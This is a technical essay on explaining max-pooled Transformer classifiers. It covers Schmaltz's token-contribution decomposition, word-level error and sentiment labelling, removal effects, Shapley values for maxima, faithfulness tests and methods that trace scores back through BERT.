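The main reason is that the sentence loss depends only on the document score, and many different sets of contributions add up to the same score. Suppose the bias is −0.5 and a faulty sentence scores 2.0, so the contributions must add up to 2.5. If all 2.5 came from "informations", that word would have a token score of 2.0 and be the only one marked. If five words contributed 0.5 each, each would have a token score of zero, and the method would mark nothing. The sentence loss would be the same in both cases. Also, once the classifier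 has detected one clear misspelling, detecting the other errors in the sentence does little to reduce the loss.

So the sentence labels don't determine which of these splits the model learns, and the choice depends on the model's design. Schmaltz calls this the model's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of solution its structure favours. How the word scores are extracted matters too. Rei and Søgaard also tried to label words from the same soft-attention network by measuring how strongly the sentence's loss responded to each word's vector. Sentence F1 was still 85.14, but word F1 fell from 28.27 to 21.65, below the 23.44 from tossing a coin for each word.

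For the same reason, agreement with annotators is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness. In the example, both splits would exactly account for how the last layer reached 2.0, but only one agrees with the annotators. In the experiments, the width-1 split is equally exact under all three losses, while its F1 varies between 38 and 44. The annotations can't show whether a recall of 36.70 means that the scores miss evidence the classifier used or that the classifier used only about a third of the errors.

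Training on word labels can raise agreement simply by teaching the model the annotators' conventions. In "has been booked in Palace Hotel", the annotators marked "in" and "Palace", the latter only because "the" is missing before it. Of these, the min-max version marks only "in", and the version trained on word labels marks only "Palace". This is a single sentence, but it shows how a model can move closer to the annotations without better explaining a sentence classifier's decision.

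### Sentiment words in edited film reviews

Few collections of film reviews label individual words, so Schmaltz derived word labels from the crowd workers' edits that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had collected. He compared the two versions of each review and labelled a word in the favourable version as positive if the edit removed or replaced it. Where "still amazed by how good this movie is" became "still annoyed by how bad this movie is", the positive words are "amazed" and "good". He labelled every other word as negative, including all the words in the unfavourable version.

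The width-1 model was trained over BERT on review labels from three sets of about 3,400 reviews each. The first set contained only original reviews, the second contained 1,700 originals and their edited versions, and the third combined the edited versions with unrelated originals. Each table cell gives the result on original test reviews, then on edited ones. Random labelling has an F0.5 of 6.0 on the original reviews and 7.6 on the edited ones.

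| Training reviews | Review accuracy (%) | Word F0.5 | Word F0.5 with tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92.8 / 88.7 | 10.5 / 11.2 | 26.2 / 22.5 |
| Originals and their edits | 90.6 / 96.5 | 20.1 / 22.0 | 32.4 / 33.1 |
| Edits and unrelated originals | 89.5 / 95.7 | 15.8 / 17.4 | 32.4 / 31.5 |

The model trained on originals classifies nine out of ten reviews correctly, but its predicted word labels are only a little better than random. Tuning the threshold on 245 reviews with annotated words more than doubles its F0.5, so the scores were informative but the cut-off at zero was in the wrong place. The method needed some annotated words to work tolerably well on the reviews, but not on the learners' essays.

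The word labels are also an imperfect standard because they mark only the words an editor changed. An editor who can reverse a review by changing three words may leave other favourable words alone, and a model gets no credit for marking those. In one review, the editor removed "not" from "You'd have to be a child to think this could not happen", so "not" counts as a positive word. A low F0.5 therefore means poor agreement with the edits, but not necessarily poor detection of sentiment.

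Training on edited reviews improved the word labels, and most of the improvement remained when the originals were unrelated to the edits. The gain seems to come mainly from the language of the edited reviews, rather than from pairing each review with its opposite. The pattern was similar on a second set of edits, which professional researchers wrote for Gardner and colleagues. Without tuning, F0.5 was 12.3 for the model trained on originals, 21.2 with the matching edits and 17.6 with unrelated originals.

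The extra layer lowers accuracy only slightly in classifying whole reviews. With about 20,700 training reviews, the decomposable classifier over the frozen larger BERT reached 93.0% on originals and 94.3% on edits. Kaushik and colleagues had adjusted all the weights of a smaller BERT and reached 93.2% and 93.9%. When Schmaltz put his layer on that same smaller BERT and kept it frozen, accuracy was 91.8% and 91.4%, which is 1.4 and 2.5 points lower than their results.

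### Traces left by the editors

If edited reviews use distinctive language, a classifier should be able to recognise them. Schmaltz trained one that correctly classified 79.6% of 976 test reviews, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was higher on unfavourable reviews (84.0%) than on favourable ones (75.2%). It also recognised 76.8% of the researchers' edits, although it had trained only on the crowd workers' edits.

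The word scores suggest that, besides "not" and "terrible", the strongest signs of an edited review are "least", "bad", "worst" and "poor", while "but" and "waste" point to an original. Counting words would miss some of this. In the development set, "bad" occurs 64 times in the originals and 61 times in the edits, but in the edits it contributes a total of 43.1 to the "edited" class. Its contribution depends on how the editors used it. Editors told to change as little as possible tend to insert a "not" or swap one adjective, which produces sentences such as "Highly, hugely not recommended!"

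According to Schmaltz, the words that the model marks in an edited review are typically among those the editor changed. He supports this with selected examples and gives no precision or recall, so the evidence is weaker than the results on learners' errors. Even if the marks are incomplete, anyone who builds a dataset by editing texts can use them to check whether the editors' habits have become a clue to the label.

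### Diagnosis codes without word labels to check against

The hospital notes from MIMIC-III have no word labels, so Schmaltz and Beam could measure only how well their model assigns codes to whole notes. Their main measure was the share of the model's top five codes that were correct in the experiment with 50 codes, and the share of its top eight in the experiment with all 8,921.

They extended min-max to many labels by applying it to each code separately. This alone can misrank the codes, because the highest token scores for different codes may be on different scales. They therefore added another cross-entropy loss on the sum of each code's document score and its highest token score.

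With 50 codes, the share of correct codes among the top five was 0.652 before this additional training and 0.654 after. The best earlier model, which pools with a separate soft attention for each code, reached 0.618. With all codes, the share among the top eight rose from 0.691 to 0.697, just below the best soft-attention model's 0.709. The model remained weak on rare codes. When every code counts equally, its F1 was only 0.040, against 0.088 for the same soft-attention model.

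These results show that min-max does not harm how well the model assigns codes. Schmaltz and Beam say its main benefit is to concentrate the token scores on fewer words, which makes highlighted notes easier to read, but they do not measure this. They illustrate the highlighting with three randomly chosen notes. In one, about a patient who had taken an overdose, the model assigned the code for depressive disorder and highlighted the word "depression". The word is an obvious reason for the code, but the hospital had not given the note that code.

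## Do the word scores predict what happens when a word is removed?

A word's contribution doesn't measure how far the document score would fall without it. In the review "The plot was dull", "dull" contributes 3.0 to the score for an unfavourable review, but removing it lowers the score by 2.55. If the review contained a second, similar "dull", removing the first might lower the score by only 0.15. The contribution depends on the highest value for each filter, while the effect of removing the word also depends on the second-highest.

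These figures describe the simplest kind of removal, which drops a token's final-layer vector just before pooling and leaves the other vectors unchanged. Deleting the word from the text and running the classifier again is a different test, because the encoder then computes new vectors for all the remaining words.

### When the runner-up takes over

Removing a token that won no filter, such as "was" in the example, leaves the document score unchanged, because every maximum came from a token that is still there. The same is true of removing all such tokens together. A short text may have few of them, though, because with 1,000 filters, nearly every token in a 15-token sentence probably wins at least one.

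When a winner goes, the token with the next-highest value on that filter takes its place. Let r(m) be this runner-up's value on filter m, or zero if no other token has a positive value. Then

fall in the score = sum of w(m) · (g(m) − r(m)) over the filters that the token won

A word's contribution is the same sum with every r(m) set to zero, so it is certain to match the fall in score when the word is removed only if no other token has a positive value on those filters. The next-highest value on the first filter after "dull" is 0.3, from "plot", so removing "dull" lowers the document score by 1.5 × (2.0 − 0.3) = 2.55, from 2.2 to −0.35, and changes the label. "Plot" contributes −0.4, but removing it raises the score by only 0.08, because "dull" then has the highest value on the second filter, 0.8.

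The gap between a word's score and the effect of removing it widens when the word is repeated. Suppose the second "dull" has a value of 1.9 on the first filter and zero on the others. The first "dull" still contributes 3.0 and the second contributes nothing. Removing the first lowers the score by 1.5 × (2.0 − 1.9) = 0.15, removing the second changes nothing, and removing both lowers the score by 2.55. Someone who tested the words one at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although together they decide the label.

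Real documents often repeat their evidence. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) studied classifiers that pool sentence vectors with soft attention. They removed the vector with the highest attention weight without rerunning the encoder. Across four collections of reviews and questions, this changed the classifier's decision in only about 9 to 14% of test documents. They attribute this partly to repeated evidence, since a question about sport may signal its topic in several sentences, any one of which is enough. The percentages could differ under max pooling, but the documents would still repeat their evidence.

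### One word can pull in both directions

A word's contribution is a net figure, because the word may win some filters that count for a class and others that count against it. Suppose a word wins two filters, each with a value of 2.0, and their weights are +1.5 and −1.5. The products, +3.0 and −3.0, sum to zero, so the word has the same contribution as one that won no filters.

Dropping this word can still change the score considerably. If the runner-up values are 1.8 on the first filter and 0.2 on the second, the score loses 0.3 from the first filter, but the second filter's deduction shrinks from 3.0 to 0.3, which adds 2.7. The score therefore rises by 2.4. If the first filter's weight were +1.75, the word would contribute +0.5, yet dropping it would still raise the score, by 2.35. So a word's contribution can fail to predict even whether removing the word raises or lowers the score.

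Listing the positive and negative products separately would at least distinguish a word that pushes the prediction in both directions from one that the last layer did not attend to, but it wouldn't solve the problem of the runner-up.

### Sharing the credit among words that could replace each other

The Shapley value, from game theory, is another way to divide a total among contributors. For one filter, a token's Shapley value is the amount it raises the maximum when tokens are added one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. Suppose two tokens have values of 2.0 and 1.9. If the 2.0 token comes first, it adds 2.0 and the other adds nothing. If the 1.9 token comes first, it adds 1.9 and the other adds 0.1. The averages are 1.05 for the 2.0 token and 0.95 for the 1.9 token, where the max-pool decomposition would give 2.0 and 0.

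Normally this calculation has to consider every subset of the tokens, and a text of 15 tokens has 32,768 subsets. A maximum is much easier. It corresponds to what game theorists call the airport game, in which, as *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) defines it, a group is worth the largest value among its members. The name comes from sharing the cost of a runway among aircraft that need different lengths. All the aircraft share the first stretch equally, those that need more share the next, and the largest pays for the last stretch alone. With N values sorted from lowest to highest, v(1) to v(N), and v(0) = 0,

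Shapley value of the token in place r = sum over ℓ = 1, …, r of (v(ℓ) − v(ℓ−1)) / (N − ℓ + 1)

The denominator is the number of tokens that reach that stretch. In the example, both tokens reach 1.9, so each gets 0.95, and the first also gets the remaining 0.1.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed how to compute Shapley values for a maximum by sorting the inputs. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) gave a faster method and extended it to a weighted sum of maxima. Its purpose was to divide credit among the web sources behind an AI-generated answer, but its formula has the same form as max pooling followed by a linear layer. The formula requires non-negative values, which the ReLU guarantees. One computes the Shapley values for each filter, multiplies them by the filter's weight and adds the results across filters. The weights can be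 negative, because reversing the sign of a total reverses the sign of every share.

For the original four-word review, the three calculations give these results:

| | The | plot | was | dull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.70 |
| Fall in the score if dropped | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0 | 2.55 | 2.49 |
| Shapley value | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 2.61 | 2.70 |

The contributions and the Shapley values both add up to the document score without the bias. The removal effects don't, and Patel and colleagues give this as one reason not to use them for dividing credit. Their other reason is that removal effects give too little credit to sources that repeat each other. Removing "was" changes nothing, but it still gets a small Shapley value because it would supply a maximum if some of the other words were missing.

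Shapley values also change more smoothly than the contributions do. When a slight change in wording raised the second filter's value at "dull" from 0.8 to 1.01, the contributions of "plot" and "dull" each moved by about 0.4, but their Shapley values moved by only about 0.04. The formula depends on the gaps between values, so near-equal values get near-equal credit. *LandscapeSHAP* (2026) makes the same point, "there is no arbitrary winner", about its use of the formula to explain predictions from the shape of data.

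Two classifiers can give different word contributions even when their scores match after every possible removal. For example, suppose classifiers A and B each have two filters, weights of 1 and no bias, and the document has two words. In classifier A, the first filter gives the words values of 2 and 1, and the second gives them 1 and 2. In classifier B, the first filter gives 3 and 2, and the second gives 0 and 1. Both last layers score 4 with both words, 3 with either word alone and 0 with neither. The Shapley values are therefore 2 and 2 in both classifiers, but the contributions are 2 and 2 in classifier A and 3 and 1 in classifier B.

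This breaks a condition that Lundberg and Lee call consistency. If a model changes so that an input's effect stays the same or grows, whatever other inputs are present, the credit for that input should not fall. From A to B, the second word's effect stays the same in every combination, but its contribution falls from 2 to 1. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that divide a prediction into a sum, only Shapley values satisfy consistency and two other conditions: the credits must add up to the prediction, and absent inputs must get no credit.

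Whether the difference is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. The two classifiers reach 4 by different steps, and the contributions correctly show which word supplied each value. This helps a user find where in the text the last layer's evidence came from. A user considering deleting one word needs the removal effect instead, and a user who wants repeated words to share the credit needs the Shapley value. All three take little compute once the filter values are known, so there is little reason to substitute one for another.

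### Deleting words from the text

The standard tests delete words from the text itself and run the whole classifier again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with rationales marked by people, defined two of them. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

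sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model ought to lose confidence when the words it relied on are removed. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone ought to support the prediction. A negative value means the model became more confident after the deletion.

If the rationale for the film review is "dull", dropping its vector lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.41, so comprehensiveness is 0.49. "Dull" alone happens to score exactly 2.2, the same as the full review, so sufficiency is zero. Both results are good. If the review contains the second "dull" and the rationale includes only the first, sufficiency is still zero, but comprehensiveness is only 0.01. The rationale is enough for the prediction, but it leaves out other evidence that is also enough.

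Because both measures use probabilities, they miss changes in a very confident prediction. A fall in the document score from 8 to 4 lowers the probability by only 0.02, while a fall from 2 to −2 lowers it by 0.76.

For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues delete the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. They compute sufficiency the same way, but keep those tokens instead of deleting them. The table shows their results for film reviews. All the results come from the same classifier, which pools with soft attention over BERT and an LSTM. The first column shows how highly each method ranked the words that annotators had marked.

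| Source of the token scores | Agreement with annotators | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The attention weights agree best with the annotators but have the lowest comprehensiveness apart from random scores. LIME agrees with the annotators little better than chance but does best on both removal tests. This supports treating plausibility and faithfulness as separate properties. However, tests that delete words favour LIME, because it computes its scores by making similar changes to the text many times and fitting a simple model to the results.

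The max-pool decomposition would be at a disadvantage for a different reason. A test that ranks the tokens once and deletes them in that order would rank the second "dull" with the other words that contribute zero, even though it contributes 1.9 × 1.5 = 2.85 once the first "dull" is deleted. Recomputing the contributions after every deletion would avoid this problem, as would ranking the tokens by Shapley value.

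Ranked Faithful Truthfulness, a test by Mylonas and colleagues, suits signed scores better. It deletes each token separately and checks whether the probability moves in the direction that the token's sign predicts. The size of the change is added if the direction is right and subtracted if it is wrong. If the token's score is zero, any change is subtracted. The test divides each result by the token's rank in importance and averages over the tokens. It would therefore penalise a word whose positive and negative products cancelled out, which a test of the top words alone would probably miss.

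Mylonas and colleagues recommend the measure partly because its scores correlate highly with how well explanations agree with human rationales. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this correlation isn't evidence that the measure captures faithfulness.

### Are shortened texts a fair test?

Deletion can produce texts unlike any in the training data, such as "The plot was" or a list of the top 5% of a review's words. If the probability then falls, the cause may be the strange input instead of the loss of evidence. Some of the results of DeYoung and colleagues suggest that this happens. On articles about medical trials, their classifier was slightly more confident on average when it saw only randomly chosen words from the article, with a sufficiency of −0.026. The classifier was weak, but random words are unlikely to be better evidence than the full article.

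One remedy is to compare each method with random deletion, as in the table. This accounts for the general effect of shortening a text, but deleting "dull" and deleting "the" may not make a sentence equally strange. Another is to retrain the model on shortened texts. DeYoung and colleagues mention such a method, ROAR, by Hooker and colleagues, but chose to reuse the existing model. Retraining makes the shortened texts familiar, but it tests a new model, which might learn to rely on words that the original ignored. The result would then reflect the data more than the original prediction.

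Lundberg and Lee average the model's predictions over values the missing input might have had, rather than leaving a gap. For text, this means trying other words in place of the deleted one. Ideally, the replacements fit the rest of the sentence, but a common shortcut treats the inputs as independent, which could again produce nonsense such as "The plot was Tuesday".

Removing vectors inside the network reduces the problem. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining attention weights after each removal so that they still summed to one. Otherwise, the document vector would have shrunk in a way that never happened in training. Max pooling needs no rescaling, since a maximum over three tokens is the same kind of quantity as a maximum over four. But the three remaining vectors still come from a sentence that contained the fourth word, and that combination never occurred in training. The result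 also applies only to the last layer.

DeYoung and colleagues called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question, and researchers still use removal as a reference. In 2025, Patel and colleagues compared their fast formula with Shapley values. To compute the Shapley values, they generated an answer from every subset of the sources and had a language model grade it. The rank correlation was above 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, which they consider strong. The result also shows that a formula can be exact for a sum of maxima but only approximate for the system around it. Some of the disagreement may come from the grading. In a Transformer with max pooling, dropping a vector and deleting a word could similarly give different results.

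Schmaltz checked the token scores against annotated words and against an approximation based on similar training examples, but reported no tests that removed words. The nearest evidence comes from his experiments with film reviews that were edited to reverse the correct label but remained readable. The classifier trained only on the originals was 92.8% accurate on originals and 88.7% accurate on edits, so its predicted label must have changed in at least 81.5% of the pairs.

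The edited words therefore mattered to the classifier, or their replacements did. Yet its word labels matched the edited words poorly, even with a tuned threshold, which is a reason not to rely on the labels to predict which changes would reverse a decision. This comparison tests the contributions only indirectly, because an edit adds evidence as well as removing it, and editors may change more words than necessary. A more direct test would compare the change in each review's document score with the contributions of the words removed and inserted. The edited reviews would allow this test without reducing any text to fragments, although the editors' habits make these reviews somewhat unnatural too.

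## Does a score at a word's position belong to that word?

The main objection to the max-pool decomposition is that the score it gives a position may not be the contribution of the word there. The position scores account exactly for the document score in terms of the final-layer vectors, but self-attention has already mixed information from the whole text into each of those vectors, so a position's score can also depend on other words.

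Take the review "The plot was not good", and suppose that one filter, with a weight of 1.5, detects negated praise. The Transformer mixes information between "not" and "good", so the vector at either word could match the filter, but only the filter's highest value counts towards the score. If the filter's value is 2.0 at "good" and 1.9 at "not", "good" contributes 3.0 to the score for an unfavourable review and "not" contributes nothing. If the two values were swapped, "not" would contribute the 3.0 instead. The document score would be the same in both cases, and the word contributions would add up to it exactly.

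Neither split measures how much each word affected the score. In the first, dropping the final-layer vector of "not" leaves the score unchanged, because the filter takes its value from "good". But the label could still depend on "not", even though its contribution is zero. Deleting the word from the text could remove nearly all of the 3.0, because the encoder would then compute the vector for "good" from a sentence of plain praise.

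The objection shows only that scores can be assigned to the wrong word. How often this happens depends on how much information the encoder moves between positions.

### How much of a word its vector keeps

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested whether they could recover a token from its vector at each layer. They ran 408 examples from a collection of paraphrases, averaging 58 tokens each, through the smaller BERT without further training. For each layer, they trained a linear map from that layer's vectors to the tokens' initial vectors, then chose the token in the same example whose initial vector was closest in angle to the map's output. On held-out examples, this identified the right token 93% of the time even at the last layer.

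This test only requires choosing among a few dozen candidates. *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* (2024) reports a harder test, which tries to regenerate the input from a language model's hidden layers. Judged by that test, Transformers keep little information that uniquely identifies the input.

A vector can also identify its token and still depend mostly on the rest of the text. To measure this, Brunner and colleagues calculated how strongly each vector responds to small changes in each token's initial vector:

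share of token i in vector j = response of vector j to token i ÷ total of its responses to all tokens

A token's median share of its own vector fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In a text of 58 tokens, equal shares would be 1.7% each, so after the twelfth layer a token still contributes about six times as much as the average token to its own vector. But for 30% of the tokens in the last two layers, another token had a larger share. The closest neighbours contributed most of the context at every depth, so a misplaced score may often be only a word or two away from its source, as with "not good".

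In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) found much less mixing within single layers. A Transformer layer adds its incoming vector to the output of self-attention through a residual connection, so most of a token's own vector passes straight through. They split the result into a part from the token's own vector and a part from the other positions, and compared their lengths. The other positions made up 18.8% on average in the smaller BERT and about 15% in the larger one. Based on attention weights alone, the figure for the smaller model would have been 97%.

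These figures are compatible with heavy mixing overall. If each of 12 layers kept 81.2% of a token's own part, only about 8% would remain at the end, though vector lengths don't multiply this neatly. The two measures also differ. Kobayashi and colleagues add up the effects of the other positions before measuring them, so opposing effects cancel, whereas Brunner and colleagues measure each token's effect before adding. Kobayashi and colleagues also leave out the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes every position separately after self-attention.

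Both are averages over whole vectors, whereas a filter responds to one particular pattern in a vector. One filter might depend almost entirely on the word itself and another almost entirely on its neighbours. In Schmaltz's main model, the part of a filter's value that comes from the ordinary word vector depends only on that word, and one could calculate it for every contribution. The rest comes from BERT's top four layers, where information from different words has already been mixed.

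### Evidence in many places, or only at the end

The encoder can also copy the same evidence to many positions. Bujel and colleagues saw signs of this when they added ordinary soft attention to RoBERTa. In the sentence about the Th17 cell, every token, including the comma, received the same value of 0.99 as the cues "may" and "seems". On the uncertainty data, RoBERTa's word F1 was 8.45, against 72.42 for the older LSTM, although its sentence F1 was slightly higher (86.25 against 84.16). It classified sentences well, but its attention gave almost no indication of which words expressed the uncertainty. Bujel and colleagues attribute this to the self-attention layers, which distribute information across the tokens before pooling.

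On learners' errors, the same design located words a little better than the LSTM did (32.16 against 28.73), so the spreading seems to depend on the task. It may also depend on the training. Bujel and colleagues fine-tuned all of RoBERTa, which allowed training to move evidence between positions, while Schmaltz froze BERT, so his filters must use the evidence where pretraining put it. Equal attention also doesn't prove that every vector holds the evidence, because averaging over all positions can work even if only some of them hold it. But if many vectors did hold it, tiny differences would determine which word each filter selected.

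In a left-to-right language model, evidence tends to collect at late positions. BERT lets every position draw on the whole text, but *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes models with a causal mask, which gives all later positions an attention weight of zero. Only the last position can then draw on the whole text. In "The plot was not good", the vector at "not" contains nothing about "good", so the negated praise cannot appear before "good". In "Good it was not", it cannot appear before "not".

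Training a model to predict the next word from everything before it rewards carrying useful information forward. If someone used such a model as a classifier with max pooling, the winning positions would probably often be at the ends of phrases or sentences, perhaps at a full stop, and the decomposition would credit those positions with evidence from earlier words. Early positions would be easier to interpret. The vector at the first position, for example, depends only on the first token, although whether it wins a filter still depends on the vectors at the other positions.

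### What Schmaltz claims for the scores

Schmaltz's caveat about explainability is that an interpretation of one set of weights may not hold for another set that produces the same behaviour. This problem is separate from mixing.

Brunner and colleagues prove a related result about attention weights for a single text. In the smaller BERT, the value vectors in each head have 64 entries. When a text has clearly more than 64 tokens, infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same output. The network uses one of these sets, but others would draw different amounts from each word, so the output alone doesn't determine how much of a score to trace back to each word.

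Schmaltz recommends the method for extracting features and tagging words, and mixing information across positions helps with tagging. In "has been booked in Palace Hotel", a filter of width 1 can only detect that "in" is wrong if the vector at "in" contains information about its neighbours. The tagger has to mark the place that needs correcting, but it doesn't have to show which words made it wrong. A teacher can therefore use a position's score as it stands to find where to look, but has to trace the score back through the encoder to find which words produced it.

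### Tracing a score back to the input words

Several methods do this by splitting every vector into shares, one for each input token, that always add up to the vector. At the start, each vector belongs entirely to its own token. Self-attention outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, so the methods apply the same weights to the shares and add them. At a residual connection, they add the shares of the two vectors being combined. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The methods split the mean among the shares and treat the standard deviation as a fixed number.

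The feed-forward network is harder, because between its two linear layers it has an activation function, a non-linear step such as the ReLU. Each method needs a rule for splitting the output of that step. Once it has one, it can carry the shares through to the last layer, where

t(n) = t(n←1) + … + t(n←N)

and t(n←k) is the share of input token k in the vector at position n. Hong and colleagues point out that any linear reading of a vector then splits in the same way. A filter's value before the ReLU is a linear reading plus a constant, so

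h(m,n) = f(m)·t(n←1) + … + f(m)·t(n←N) + a(m)

The traced contribution of token k is therefore the sum of w(m)·(f(m)·t(n(m)←k)) over all filters with a positive winning value.

In "The plot was not good", the filter's value of 2.0 at "good" might consist of 1.3 from "not", 0.9 from "good" and −0.2 from the other words, with no constant. Multiplying these by the weight of 1.5 gives 1.95, 1.35 and −0.30, which again add up to 3.0. The teacher would now see that the score depended on both "not" and "good".

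Applying these methods to Schmaltz's model would require recording the shares at all four BERT layers that the filters use, and giving the part from each ordinary word vector entirely to its own word. The filters' constants would remain a separate term unless a further rule divided them. The published tests of these methods used standard classifiers or language models, so their accuracy with max-pooled filters is unknown.

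### Three ways to split the same number

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) replaces the activation function with a straight line through zero and the point the network reached. It multiplies every share by the line's slope, which is the output divided by the input. The line matches the real function only at that point, but this is enough to keep the total exact. *DecompX* also divides each bias among the tokens, giving more to those whose shares are larger and better aligned with the bias, and follows the shares through the classifier's final layers. The resulting shares can be positive or negative, and they add up to the score of each class.

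Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, divide every vector into only two parts, one from a chosen word or phrase and one from everything else. At a ReLU, they average the chosen part's effect when it is added before the rest and when it is added after, which is the Shapley value for two contributors. Hong and colleagues use a softmax to divide the output, so no word's share of a positive output can be negative.

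Suppose a ReLU receives 3.0 from "not" and −1.0 from "good". The total input is 2.0, so the output is 2.0, which the rules divide as follows.

| Rule | "not" | "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (DecompX) | 3.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| Average of two orders (contextual decomposition) | 2.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 |
| Softmax (DePass) | 1.96 | 0.04 | 2.00 |

All three totals are exact, so they can't be used to tell which split is right. The splits differ most importantly when one word cancels another's effect. Suppose a ReLU that responds to praise receives 3.0 from "good" and −3.5 from "not". Its output is zero, and the straight-line and softmax rules give both words zero. Contextual decomposition gives 1.5 to "good" and −1.5 to "not", which shows that "not" cancelled the praise. It can also treat "not good" as a single phrase, which avoids dividing the credit between the two words.

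Instead of approximating RoBERTa's activation function, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, replaced it during fine-tuning. RoBERTa normally uses GELU, a smoother relative of the ReLU, and they used a ReLU. Because a ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, the network is linear for any one text if the attention weights and standard deviations are fixed. Without biases, their rule gives the same split as the straight-line approximation. Their improved version passes the biases' part through each ReLU separately and divides the rest of the ReLU's output among the words.

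All of these methods treat the attention weights as fixed. "Not" can affect the vector at "good" by supplying information, which the shares include, or by changing how much "good" attends to other words, which they leave out. Yang and colleagues compared the slopes through the two routes. On short film-review sentences, the average size was 0.0006 through the attention weights and standard deviations, against 10.35 through everything else. In translation, it was 2.26 against 15.05, so the omitted route was substantial there. However, these slopes only describe small changes. Deleting "not" is a large change, and it could alter an attention weight a great deal even if a slight change to the word barely affects that weight.

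### How the traced scores do in deletion tests

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX by replacing the highest-scoring tokens with BERT's mask symbol. The symbol was common in pretraining, so the masked texts were closer to the model's training data than texts with gaps would have been. They measured how far the predicted class's probability fell, averaged over different amounts of masking. On film-review sentences, the average fall was 0.627 for DecompX, 0.416 for ALTI, an earlier method that reduces each layer to a table of weights before combining the layers, and 0.340 for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. DecompX also came first on three other datasets. When only its top 10% of tokens were kept, accuracy on the film reviews fell by only 2.64 points from 92.89%.

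The improved method of Yang and colleagues also did well when they deleted the top 20% of tokens. On the film-review sentences, it scored 57.7 on a similar measure, against 53.3 for deleting each word in turn and 5.7 for random scores. On full-length reviews, it scored 87.1, against 65.1 for the best competing method. But on translation, deleting each word in turn did slightly better (68.8 against 68.0).

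An example from Yang and colleagues shows why tracing can help with repeated evidence. The classifier wrongly labelled the sentence "if steven soderbergh's 'solaris' is a failure it is a glorious failure" as negative. The traced scores credited both occurrences of "failure", while integrated gradients and single-word deletion missed the first. The prediction changed only when the researchers masked both occurrences.

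The evidence for contextual decomposition's word scores is weaker. Hsu and colleagues list high-scoring phrases that clearly match their class, such as "a beautiful madness" for positive reviews. They also surveyed 11 graduate students, who ranked four methods by how much each helped them trust a model. Contextual decomposition had an average rank of 2.1, ahead of LIME and the Shapley-based method SHAP and similar to integrated gradients. The survey measured trust, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The paper also reports a faithfulness result, but it tests which attention heads matter for classifying pathology reports rather than the word scores. The selected heads recovered 46.0% of the full model's performance, against 41.9% for an earlier method.

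### Changing the network so that its score splits by word

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, redesigned the network so that its output is a sum over the input words. For a given text, an ordinary network with ReLUs can be written as

f(x) = W(x)·x + b(x)

where x holds the initial word vectors and both W and b depend on the text. The product W(x)·x splits by word, but b(x) doesn't. They therefore removed every bias, along with the activation functions in the final classifying layers, and fine-tuned the altered model. What remains is W(x)·x, and each word's contribution is its own part of that product.

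They also replaced each linear unit with a B-cos unit, which gives the model its name:

output = ŵ·x × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the unit's weights scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input's direction matches them. Raising B above 1 weakens the response to poor matches. For an input of length 10, an ordinary unit with weights of length 1 and no bias gives 8 for a cosine of 0.8 and 2 for a cosine of 0.2. With B = 1.5, the outputs are about 7.2 and 0.9, so the close match counts eight times as much as the poor one instead of four times. This pushes the model to rely on fewer, clearer patterns.

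The change lowers accuracy somewhat. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 94.06% to 91.00%, although further pretraining of the altered network raised it to 92.87%. Wang and colleagues describe the loss on news topics and hate speech as about 1%, but in one of their hate speech comparisons the standard model scores 80.77% and the B-cos model 78.64%, a difference of 2.1 points.

The table shows comprehensiveness in percentage points, averaged over masking levels from 10% to 90% of the tokens. The first three rows are for explanations of a standard BERT, and the last is for explanations of a B-cos BERT. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by changing the text many times.

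| Method | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 44.95 | 51.45 | 22.64 |
| Shapley sampling | 43.96 | 58.29 | 44.86 |
| DecompX | 52.16 | 57.94 | 44.86 |
| B-cos | 64.22 | 74.18 | 59.66 |

The table is also an independent check on DecompX, which did about as well as Shapley sampling or better. DecompX took 0.76 seconds per film review, compared with 37 seconds for Shapley sampling and 0.08 seconds for B-cos.

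The B-cos scores have a clear lead, but they explain a different model. A classifier that relies on fewer words will lose more confidence when those words are removed, whatever method is used to find them. Wang and colleagues also computed W(x)·x for the standard model on hate speech and got a comprehensiveness of 44.92, almost the same as DecompX's. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the network, not the scoring formula.

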